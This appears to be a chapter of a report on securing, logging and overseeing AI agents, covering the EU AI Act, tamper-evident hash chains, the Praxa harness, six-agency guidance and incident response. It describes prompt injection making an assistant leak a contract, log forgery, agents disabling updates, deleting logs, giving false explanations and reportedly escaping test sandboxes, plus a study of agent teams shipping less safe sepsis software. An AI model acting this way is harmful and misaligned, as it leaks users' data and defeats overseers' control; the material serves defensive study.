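A simple experiment shows how much checking the public log leaves to human inspectors. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) examined a newer use of Private Cloud Compute, in which it turns raw iPhone camera data into a photograph with proof of its origin. They built a small imitation of the system with two programs that returned the same photograph, but one also kept enough information to reconstruct a small version of it.

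The second program ran one training step on each photograph and saved part of the gradient, the set of adjustments that training would make to a model. In this simple network, each part of the gradient for the weights (*g_W*) equals the gradient for the bias (*g_b*) multiplied by the image *x*. Anyone with the saved numbers can therefore compute *x* = *g_W* / *g_b*, provided *g_b* is not zero. This recovered the 64-by-64-pixel version of each of the 27 test photographs almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of data.

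Both programs passed the attestation and log checks because the researchers had put both on the approved list. When they removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it. The checks worked correctly, but they established only which program had run. Husain and Nguyen quote a 2004 paper by Haldar and colleagues that made the same objection to attestation.

The experiment is not evidence that Apple keeps or trains on anyone's photographs, and Husain and Nguyen do not suggest it is. It also leaves out some of Apple's defences. On a real server, the program would need a way to get the saved data out before the next restart. Outside researchers could find the extra code in the published release, though they might miss it, particularly if the behaviour depended on a model's parameters rather than ordinary code. Husain and Nguyen recommend denying the photo program permanent storage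 and outgoing connections unless it needs them, and having independent reviewers check those permissions. It is much easier to verify that a program has no outgoing connection than to verify that it will never misuse one.

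## The European logging duty and how to build a reliable record

When approved software does something its owner never intended, the organisation has to work out what happened from its records. In the European Union, some organisations will soon be legally required to keep such records. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (Annex III), and AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I).

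The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. In one European Commission example, the provider develops a CV-screening tool and a bank deploys it. A recruiter's model that obeys a line hidden in a candidate's CV would therefore come under these rules. Alice's email assistant probably would not if it only handles her correspondence.

### What the Act requires

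*Article 12*, as published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people notice when a system becomes dangerous or changes substantially, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. The bank could log only the time and score of each CV, or the full text the model read. Only the full text would reveal the hidden line. ANSSI's list in R29 is far more specific, but it isn't binding.

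Article 12 specifies the minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. R29 leaves out the last item, the record of human approval.

Under *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, places a matching duty on providers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the bank uses the CV tool as an online service, the provider may hold the entire log, and the bank would need a contract that gives it access. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to believe it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform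 the provider or distributor and the authorities.

*Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar control. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this for police, migration and border authorities.

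Article 15 covers cybersecurity and requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance, including by poisoning training data or designing inputs that make a model err. Neither Article 12 nor Article 15 explicitly requires a log that reveals tampering, and the requirement to resist outsiders does not cover an administrator who deletes an embarrassing entry. A provider could therefore log everything in a file its own staff can edit.

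### Start dates, standards and the military exclusion

None of these duties applies yet. For Annex III systems, they were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect six days before that date. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendment attributes the unexpectedly heavy compliance burden partly to late technical standards and partly to delays in setting up the national bodies that will assess and supervise systems.

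The rules are more lenient for systems already in use. If the bank starts using its CV tool before December 2027, the duties apply only if the tool's design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A ministry could therefore run an older system for more than two and a half years after the main start date before the logging rules apply.

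Two standards are meant to give providers a technical way to meet Article 12. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, defines common requirements for AI logs and a model for the information in them. The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has gone to members of the standards bodies as a draft for comment. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, noted in June that the international standard had reached its final draft but that neither standard was finished. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the international standard as a final draft in September. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. Providers of Annex III systems would then have less than six months to adapt, so cautious providers will have to start from the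 drafts.

The Act does not apply to systems that organisations market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, holds whether the user is an army or a private contractor. An army that wants reliable logs therefore has to require them through its own rules and contracts. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the border between national security and public security is unclear. An interior ministry might use one system both against foreign spies and in ordinary criminal cases. The word "exclusively" suggests that the Act would cover the criminal cases, but the ministry may well disagree.

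### A log that reveals changes

An attacker who has taken over a system, or an employee who has made a mistake, may want to alter the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry is stored with a hash computed from the entry itself and from the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Suppose a log records how many files an assistant opened in each of three sessions: 12, 250 and 8. Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, which is hard to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds 17 times the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

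| Entry | Files opened | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 31 × 0 + 17 × 12 = 204 | 204 |
| 2 | 250 | 31 × 204 + 17 × 250 = 10,574 | 574 |
| 3 | 8 | 31 × 574 + 17 × 8 = 17,930 | 930 |

Someone now changes the 250 to 25 to hide a mass download. An auditor recomputes the second hash, gets 31 × 204 + 17 × 25 = 6,749, and keeps 749. The log has 574, so the auditor knows something is wrong. If the forger has also replaced 574 with 749, the mismatch appears in the third hash instead. That hash should now be 355, because 31 × 749 + 17 × 8 = 23,355, but the log still has 930.

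The toy function is easy to cheat. The forger could change an entry from 250 files to 1,250 unnoticed, because both give the same hash. No one has found two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

But even with a perfect function, a forger who can edit the whole log can also replace the 930 with 355, so that every line agrees with the one before it. The calculation needs no secret, so anyone can redo it from the first altered entry to the end. Deleting the latest entries is even easier. Without entry 3, the log ends at 574, and both remaining lines are correct. This is a serious weakness because an intruder's most recent actions are at the end of the log.

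The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash where the forger cannot reach it, for example with an audit office or another organisation. If the audit office noted "three entries, 930", it will spot both the rewritten log ending in 355 and the shortened one ending in 574. It needs only the number of entries and the hash, so it doesn't have to see which files the assistant opened. Entries written since the last copy remain unprotected, so an organisation that sends a copy every hour could lose up to an hour of its log without anyone being able to prove it.

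A hash chain also protects only what the system wrote. If the logging software never recorded the download, or recorded it falsely, the chain will preserve the error. The organisation therefore has to protect the software that writes the entries and keep the agent from writing to the log.

### Whose authority and whose text

An intact log may still lack the information an investigator needs. Surapani and colleagues want software to check both delegated authority and the origin of content at each tool call, and they keep the two in separate trails. The delegation trail runs from the human user through the organisation, the main agent and any helper agents to the tool. The provenance trail follows the content and shows where it can go.

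In Alice's case, the delegation trail looks normal because it runs from Alice through her assistant to the mail tool. The provenance trail begins with the stranger's email. An investigator needs both trails to see that the assistant used Alice's authority to act on an outsider's text. The same tool can appear on both trails, because the assistant has permission to read the inbox and the hostile text came from there.

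The web standards body W3C published a general format for such records, called PROV, in 2013. It describes how things, activities and the people or programs responsible for them relate to one another. In PROV's terms, the contract is a thing, sending it is an activity, and the assistant is a program acting for Alice.

### Praxa: separating a request from its effect

Many logs also don't clearly separate what an agent tried to do from what happened. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes Praxa, a harness that keeps the two separate and records each action in stages. A harness is the software around a model that turns its output into actions.

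| Stage | Source of the record | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model | The model asked for the action |
| Admitted or denied | Fixed rules outside the model | The rules did or did not allow it |
| Dispatched | A broker, the component that holds the passwords | The request went out |
| Verified, failed or uncertain | A separate check of the outside system | Whether the action had its effect |

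Praxa admits an action only if it meets seven conditions. The user's identity must be genuine, the request must belong to the right organisation, and the action must fall within what the user delegated. Any necessary approval must exist, enough budget must remain, the permission must not have been revoked, and the rules must allow this kind of action on this target. If any condition fails, no prompt can override the refusal. None of the conditions covers where the idea for the action came from, which CaMeL's labels track. The stranger's request to forward Alice's contract could therefore pass, unless the organisation required approval for outside mail or restricted the recipients.

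Suppose an assistant that prepares grant payments for Nadia's ministry proposes to pay an association €5,000, and Nadia approves. Praxa ties her approval to that exact action, so it would not cover a different account number. The broker sends the order to the bank, but the connection drops before the bank answers. A simpler agent might report success, or try again and pay twice. Praxa marks the payment "uncertain" and checks the ministry's account through a separate connection. If the payment appears there, the record changes to "verified". Each order also has its own identifier, meant to prevent a repeated order from causing a second payment.

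Praxa applies a similar separation to changes in the agent itself. A new version can go into service only after an evaluation and a separate review with a signed decision, so a good test score alone cannot activate it.

### What Creadore tested

Creadore's evidence is about whether the software behaves as designed. One fixed version of the code passed all 1,027 tests of individual functions and all 89 tests in an environment like the one where it would run. The tests covered 70.84% of the lines of code, just above Creadore's own minimum of 70%. Creadore ran the tests personally and did not keep the detailed results for publication. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests because the central code is private.

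A second experiment measured whether extra checking helps an agent finish its work. Using GPT-4.1 mini, Creadore ran 12 computer tasks three times each with a plain agent, and three times each with an agent that had added planning, self-checking and the ability to undo changes. Each agent passed 17 of its 36 attempts, but the second used 37% more input tokens and 51% more output tokens. Creadore suggests that the checks may not have helped because the same model did both the work and the checking, so it could miss its own mistakes. The experiment is too small to show that such checks are useless, but it gives some reason not to rely on a model to certify its own results.

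In a third comparison, two ways of coordinating agents each completed all 180 trials, and the newer one used 37% fewer tokens. Only 30 of the trials in each group involved a model. The result concerns efficiency and adds little support for Praxa's records.

None of this tests whether Praxa can withstand an attacker. A related application passed checks on 80 prepared prompt injection cases, but these used known attacks. Creadore has designed a larger trial, not yet run, with 420 scenarios that include forged permissions, swapped approvals, false confirmations and repeated deliveries. It would compare Praxa with three simpler set-ups, using a simulated outside service to record what happened so that the results would not depend on any system's own account. Praxa is a sensible design for a record, and there is good evidence that the code follows the design, but none yet that the record would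 withstand deliberate falsification.

### Why did the model do it?

If investigators ask the assistant why it forwarded the contract, its answer may be plausible without describing what caused the action, because the answer is model output like any other. A hostile email could even instruct the assistant to give a false explanation, such as that Alice's manager had requested the contract.

This objection is correct, and a good reason to build the record from things other software can observe: the text that went into the model, the tool calls that came out, and their effects. Praxa takes this approach by treating the model's statements as proposals. The model's stated reasons may still be worth keeping as clues, since they may quote the line it followed, but the log should label them as text the model generated.

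Investigators can also test for a cause directly. They can run the same model 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times with the stranger's email removed. If the model tries to send the contract in 18 of the first runs and none of the second, the email is very probably the cause. This test requires the complete prompt, the settings and the same version of the model. Creadore's experiment recorded only the name under which an outside company offered the model, so nobody can prove that the version stayed the same. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can keep the exact model file.

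### Logs too long to read

A complete log of an agent's work quickly grows too long for anyone to read. Creadore's 72 attempts at computer tasks took about 42 minutes and used roughly 3.9 million input tokens, equivalent to almost three million words of ordinary English. Much of this was probably repetition, because an agent typically resends its earlier steps to the model with each new one.

The storage problem is fairly easy to solve, because the system can store each piece of text once and refer to it by its hash. Reading the log is harder, but the log can have a short layer with one line for each proposal, permission and effect, and the full text beneath it. An auditor would read the short layer and open the full text only where something looks odd.

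The short layer is reliable only if the software that produces it works correctly. Creadore's summary first reported that the agent with added checks had undone its changes three times and checked its work 13 times, because the summarising program had kept only one of the three attempts at each task. Across all 36 attempts, the agent had undone its changes 13 times and checked its work 42 times. Creadore could correct the mistake because the full records still existed, which is a strong argument for keeping them at least for a while.

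### Personal data in the log

A full log of Nadia's assistant contains the association's letters and everything she typed, so it can reveal applicants' private affairs, how fast she works and what she has to look up. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this notice does not make the log less intrusive.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which the CNIL enforces in France, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for their purpose. The AI Act's six-month minimum is subject to data protection law, so an organisation cannot cite the Act to justify keeping everything for years. The CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2026) advises developers to log access to data and models and to analyse those logs, automatically in real time if possible. It also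 advises them to minimise personal data and set a retention period, but it gives no number of months for logs, so each organisation has to justify the period it chooses.

There is a sharper conflict within the AI Act itself, which can require police to delete data that it also requires to be logged. When police search recorded footage for a suspect's face, the log must include the input that produced a match. In some cases they may start the search first and request authorisation within 48 hours. If a judge or other authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search. In a simple hash chain, deleting the log entry that contains this data would look the same as tampering.

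A better design keeps personal data out of the chain. The system stores the footage separately and logs only a hash of the footage combined with a long random number. When the police delete the footage and the random number, the chain remains intact and still shows that a search took place. Without the random number, someone could work out data that is short or easy to guess, for example by hashing every name on a staff list and seeing which one matches.

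Routine deletion of old entries is simpler. In the three-entry log, an organisation can delete the first entry and keep its hash, 204, as the new starting point, so an auditor can still check the other two. The organisation could keep full texts for the shortest period it can justify and keep the list of tool calls for longer, with names replaced by codes. It could also suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an attack. If the attack is discovered only after the texts have been deleted, investigators may still be able to prove which files left the organisation, but not which email caused the leak.

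## The six-agency guidance of 2026 on AI agents

Six cybersecurity agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: one each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two from the United States, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA (2026) announced the guidance on 30 April and encouraged organisations that use agents, including those in the defence sector, to adopt its recommendations. One of the scenarios in the guidance ends with a log that shows an attacker's actions under the name of a trusted agent. Such a log can mislead an investigator even if it is complete and unaltered.

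The agencies advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, including zero trust, rather than as a separate discipline. They go into much more detail than ANSSI and BSI about how agents should identify themselves, pass authority to one another and obtain approval.

### Five kinds of risk

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires. The agencies mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Attackers can also steal an agent's keys, which is easier if several agents share a key or nobody ever changes it.

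Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. In the agencies' example, a customer support agent uses another company's scheduling component, and the software checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use account functions that should require a new check each time. Because little separates the agents, the attacker can then reach those that handle billing and refunds.

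Behaviour risks concern what an agent does with the access it has. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might disable security updates because they require restarts. In another example, a malicious employee asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies class this as a behaviour risk, but it would fit just as well under privilege, since an agent that installs patches has no need to delete logs.

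Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside data. If one agent outputs a made-up answer and the next relies on it, the error can spread through the whole system. A small fault in coordination can also make agents hand tasks back and forth until they use up the available computing power.

Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the data and a third makes the payment, an investigator may find parts of the decision in several logs and still not know which agent or design choice was at fault.

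The agencies use hypothetical examples and give no figures for how often such failures happen. The five categories are useful as a checklist, but they therefore do not help an organisation decide where to spend its money first.

### From a low-risk tool to an approved payment

In the agencies' procurement scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the agent's output without checking it. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The agencies do not specify the tool, so suppose it looks up suppliers' addresses.

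1. The attacker uses the tool to act with the agent's privileges. The agencies recommend a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, with its own keys or certificates, and connections on which both sides prove who they are. The finance system could then distinguish a request from the address tool from one sent by the agent.
2. The attacker sends requests to the finance system. The organisation should keep a registry of permitted agents and their roles, and refuse any agent or key that is not in it. Regularly comparing the registry with the agents actually running would also expose an extra agent that the attacker had started.
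3. The attacker changes a contract, using permissions that nobody has reviewed since the first day. The agencies want a central policy decision point to check identity and authorisation at every request, so that a permission withdrawn last week no longer works today.
4. Other agents act on what the procurement agent sends them. If one agent passes authority to another, that authority should have an expiry time, and the system should record who granted it.
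5. The attacker approves a payment. The agencies recommend separate roles, such as an orchestrator that assigns work, a reader that gathers information and an actuator that carries out actions. An agent that reads suppliers' data would then be unable to pay anyone.
6. The log shows that a trusted agent changed the contract and approved the payment, so nobody is alarmed. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them.

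The identity controls work well if the attacker uses the tool to contact the finance system directly. But the tool could also return an address with an instruction attached, and the procurement agent might follow it. The agent would then be a confused deputy with a genuine certificate, a registry entry and a valid permission, so none of these checks would stop it.

Separating the roles is a better defence in this case, because the agent that reads the tool's output cannot make payments. But that agent still has to report to the orchestrator, and its report may include the hostile instruction, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in their demonstration with the job applicants' details. The agencies recommend strict controls on such handoffs, but they also advise that agents "consider the trust level of data sources", which makes the defence depend partly on the model's judgement. CaMeL's labels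 would track the trust level of data more reliably.

Write protection would not have corrected the log in the scenario either, because every entry was true, including the agent's approval of the payment. The agencies also recommend keeping a record of the tools an agent uses and the information it retrieves, which an investigator would need to find the address tool's strange output.

### Authority with an expiry time

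Suppose a purchasing officer called Paul needs printer paper. At 9.00 he authorises the orchestrator to spend up to €3,000 on it before noon. At 9.20 the orchestrator authorises the actuator to pay one supplier €2,400 within ten minutes. The system records both grants in what the agencies call a grant chain. An auditor can trace the payment back to Paul, and the finance system can refuse a payment of €24,000 or one that arrives at 9.45.

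Expiry times are most useful against stolen keys, since a key that worked on Monday morning no longer works by the afternoon. They help much less against the compromised address tool, because the agent calls that tool while buying the paper, when the agent's authority is still valid. The limits on amount and supplier still apply, but if the grant names only the supplier and the tool provides the bank account, the attacker can still take the €2,400.

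The agencies' wording on delegation is unclear at one point. They would prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". This could mean that every delegation needs approval, or that an agent may delegate without approval if it sets an expiry timer and records the chain of grants. An organisation that uses agents for payments would be wise to choose the stricter reading.

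### Approval by several agents

The agencies match the form of approval to the stakes. For an action with moderate stakes, several agents must approve. For an action with high stakes, a person must approve as well. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

The guidance recommends classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, but it sets no threshold between moderate and high stakes. An organisation might reasonably treat an order for paper as moderate-stakes and a change to a supplier's bank details as high-stakes.

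Whether several agents are safer than one depends on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose a forged invoice fools a reviewing agent one time in ten. If three agents err independently, it fools all three only once in a thousand times:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the three agents run on the same model and read the same invoice, they may well make the same mistake. In the extreme case, anything that fools one agent fools all three, and the forged invoice still gets through one time in ten. The agencies do not require the approving agents to run on different models or use different evidence, so an organisation could follow the rule and gain almost no protection.

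### Agents that check less in a team

There is also evidence that agents behave differently when they share responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

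Nobody could meet both the safety goal and the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis. Treating 14 patients costs $990 on average and treating 15 costs $1,025, so staying within the budget means missing at least half of the sepsis cases. Catching 27 of them costs at least $1,445 on average. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for the budget.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the agent team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

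The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each programmer's work before it counted as finished. They tried dedicated reviewers, peer review among the programmers, and review by the manager. They also repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably brought the team back to the single agent's level.

In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice, which may explain why they did worse than single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to four once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. This supports the explanation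 but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them at random.

Two changes together helped most. The manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one programmer became the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Teams with both changes scored on average 32 points higher than ordinary ones.

The results were less clear in a second task, where the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between popularity and accuracy. The team's safety score was three points lower with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points lower with the other models. The combination again worked most reliably, but it closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.6, and diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the difference.

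The study tests the agencies' approval rule only indirectly. Its reviewers approved pieces of software, and it did not ask several agents to agree on a single action such as a payment. It included no attacker, and every team consisted of copies of one Claude model. Checking a payment against an order is also easier than predicting how a medical program will behave. Still, the reviewers failed even when instructed to look for safety problems, which is a good reason not to treat the number of approvals as evidence of safety.

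An organisation could make one agent responsible for the whole purchase and show it the order, the contract and the supplier's earlier invoices. But the successful safety lead could change any file, and an agent with that much power over purchasing would resemble the over-privileged agent in the agencies' scenario. It would be safer to let the purchasing agent read everything and block payments but not make them. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with only a veto. In the closest arrangement they tested, programmers reported concerns to a manager who could not edit files, and this did not reliably close the gap.

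A similar effect may influence the person who approves high-stakes actions. Someone who sees that three agents have already approved an invoice may check it less carefully than someone who sees only the invoice. The organisation could hide the agents' verdicts until the person has decided.

### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". The advice was deliberate, since the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a web version last modified in September, repeats it.

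The advice makes more sense as a default for the present than as a literal rule. Taken literally, it would oblige a defence ministry to withdraw any agent that supports an important mission, which the agencies never ask for. It would also make their rule for high-stakes approvals unnecessary. The agencies want organisations to start with low-risk tasks, extend an agent's freedom gradually, and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and tests mature.

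The agencies' description of testing justifies the caution. Results from existing evaluations can change with small differences in wording, and the evaluations cover only part of what happens in real use. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. By the agencies' account, these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", so high assurance about an agent is not yet possible.

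Deciding which tasks are low-risk is harder. In the procurement scenario, the attack began with a tool that the agencies call low-risk, and it succeeded because the tool was connected to an agent that could pay suppliers. Looking up an address is harmless in itself. An organisation therefore has to classify an agent by everything it can reach, including through other agents, and many assistants that seem modest would no longer qualify as low-risk.

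### Google's case for going beyond zero trust

The six agencies treat zero trust as a suitable foundation for agents. Valente and Zalewski (2026) argue in *Beyond Zero* that it needs an extension. Google introduced its version of zero trust, BeyondCorp, in 2014. According to the paper, BeyondCorp assumed that users are human, that they act at human speed, and that an application is the right place to draw a boundary. Agents break all three assumptions. Valente and Zalewski describe an infrastructure strained by authorising tens of millions of machine-driven actions per second.

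Beyond Zero checks each action on each piece of data. Fixed rules form a "floor" that always applies. Above that floor, an AI system considers the user's job, current assignment and recent behaviour, the sensitivity of the data, and what the agent appears to be trying to do. The system can allow the action, refuse it or require further proof, such as a touch on a security key.

Valente and Zalewski illustrate this with SalesGenie, an agent that tries to open a confidential strategy document. BeyondCorp lets it in because the agent and its user both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports. Beyond Zero finds that the user works only on financial-services accounts in one region, while the document normally concerns only the strategy and finance teams. The user must confirm that the request was intentional, then ask the team that owns the document for approval. If the user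 fails these checks and a longer investigation finds signs of theft, the system restricts the user's access.

The example departs less from zero trust than the name suggests. Its deciding rule is that access to highly confidential data requires a matching work assignment, which ANSSI's attribute-based access control can already express. Checking every action is not new either. Google mainly adds AI that looks for suspicious patterns and keeps the attributes up to date, a task ANSSI considered a weak point.

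Critics object to letting AI make access decisions at all. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026), a news report on Google's model, cites practitioners who consider such decisions harder to predict, test and audit than fixed rules. One commenter wrote that "non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea". Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) explain in *Going Beyond Zero* that Google combines AI decisions with a baseline of fixed rules because a fully dynamic model would be difficult to verify.

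That answer is convincing as long as the AI can only add restrictions. A mistake would then delay an employee, but could not open a file that the fixed rules protect. Valente and Zalewski also envisage a later stage in which the AI waives some checks, such as the security key, when it rates the risk as low. An error could then let an attacker in. The AI reads agents' prompts and plans, so hostile text could reach it too.

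There is little evidence yet of how well the model works. Adkins and Ramamoorthy report that early internal prototypes and deployments improve detection of access abuse, but they give no figures. Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design company Canva, calls the paper "aspirational" in a response quoted by InfoQ, and doubts that ordinary companies can adopt the model quickly. They would need software suppliers to support checks on individual actions, and enough staff to handle false alarms.

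The two sides agree more about identity. Valente and Zalewski call for an industry standard that ties every action to a specific agent, a controlling user and a task. Paul's grant chain would contain the same information, but without a common standard each supplier may record it differently.

### Unfinished zero-trust work in US agencies

The six agencies list frameworks such as zero trust among the security measures to have in place before introducing agents, but many organisations have not finished implementing them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 22 civilian agencies' zero-trust planning. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, published on 18 November 2026, found that only five had addressed all the selected federal guidance by August. Agency officials cited limited staff and funding among the reasons the others had not.

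FedScoop's headline *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) overstates GAO's finding. GAO compared the agencies' planning with federal guidance and did not establish that five agencies are secure or that 17 are not. Twenty of the 22 agencies had complete plans for zero trust, and GAO notes that agencies are still introducing zero trust on their systems.

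The gaps still matter for AI agents. Under federal guidance, agencies should document how far zero trust has progressed on their most valuable and highest-impact systems. According to FedScoop, 13 agencies had done this fully, six partly and three not at all. An agency without that information cannot easily tell which of its systems would check an agent's requests and which would accept them after a single login. GAO's criteria also included identifying the users and assets on agency-wide systems. An agency that cannot list its users and devices will struggle to keep a registry of agents that may exist for only a few minutes.

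GAO made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies. Thirteen agreed, and four neither agreed nor disagreed. The Department of Health and Human Services said it tracks progress across its many component agencies instead of writing one central plan. This is reasonable for a large department, but an AI agent that works across several components would still need one authority to decide what it may do.

An organisation can deploy an agent before its whole network meets the standard by putting the agent in a small, separate system with its own registry, enforcement point and logs, and connecting it only to services that check each request. This limits what the agent can do but fits the agencies' advice to start with low-risk tasks. Connecting the agent to an old finance system that accepts requests from anyone on the internal network would remove much of the benefit.

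The US Defense Department, which the review of civilian agencies did not cover, has a 2027 deadline for zero trust. In an earlier review of 24 of the department's business IT programmes, GAO found that four had no plan for meeting it. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, describes a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform, and cites experts who regard zero trust as "a moving target, not an end state". The organisation in the procurement scenario assumed the opposite when it reviewed its agent's permissions only once.

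## Detecting and stopping a misbehaving agent

Even an organisation that regularly reviews its agents' permissions has to notice when an agent misuses them and stop it in time. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for doing so. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI. A generative model with software that gives it tools counts as an SI agent, so Alice's email assistant would be one.

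The agencies wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the practices may also suit organisations that only use such agents. Johnson reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) that the document appeared in October, after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that summer that their models had left test environments and broken into real organisations' systems.

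### Incidents without an attacker

The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise human oversight of the agent or the operator's limits on its task. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that did not become such an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

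By this definition, the theft of Alice's contract was not a control incident, because the assistant followed instructions in the stranger's email, and the agencies count actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. The six agencies' example of an agent that disables security updates to keep a server running fits the definition much better. Raunak and Cihon (2026) had proposed a similar division in May in *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides. They separate attacks on an AI system, including prompt injection, from harm caused by misuse or malfunction.

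The distinction matters more for the investigation than for the first response. A supervisor who sees an agent sending a contract outside the organisation cannot yet know whether a hidden instruction caused it, and should stop the agent either way.

### From preparation to public reporting

Suppose a laboratory lets a coding agent repair software overnight in a sandbox. The agencies' ten practices fall into five stages: prepare (1 and 2), detect (3 and 4), respond (5 and 6), recover (7) and report (8 to 10). In the laboratory they might look like this:

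1. Design and implement technical controls. The laboratory gives the agent only the access it needs and routes its network traffic through a monitored gateway to a short list of approved servers. It uses fresh machines for each run and closes off places where an agent could leave material for a later run or copy the model. It also builds the means to stop the agent before anyone needs it.
2. Build organisational and personnel readiness. Staff agree on what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, then rehearse their response. They open a channel through which outsiders can report problems, and bring in independent auditors.
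3. Monitor for unexpected activity. A request to a server that is not on the list raises an alarm, as does a sudden burst of file copying.
4. Validate and secure the monitors. Engineers trigger harmless violations to check that the alarm arrives, and make sure the agent cannot change the monitor's settings.
5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. The laboratory keeps tamper-evident logs and copies the agent's machine before anyone cleans it. Fresh machines for each run make this urgent, because discarding the old one destroys whatever was on it.
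6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. Depending on severity, the laboratory blocks one connection, suspends the agent or ends the run.
7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. Engineers close the gap that the agent used and look for similar ones. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have informed them of the risks.
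8. Coordinate with affected parties. If the agent reached another company's server, the laboratory tells that company what happened and when.
9. Notify the government.
10. Share information publicly, so that other laboratories can check for the same weakness.

Much of this is ordinary security work, and the agencies tie many of the steps to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. Their one departure from it is to advise organisations to design controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A forgotten open connection that no employee would find is therefore a serious fault in an agent's sandbox.

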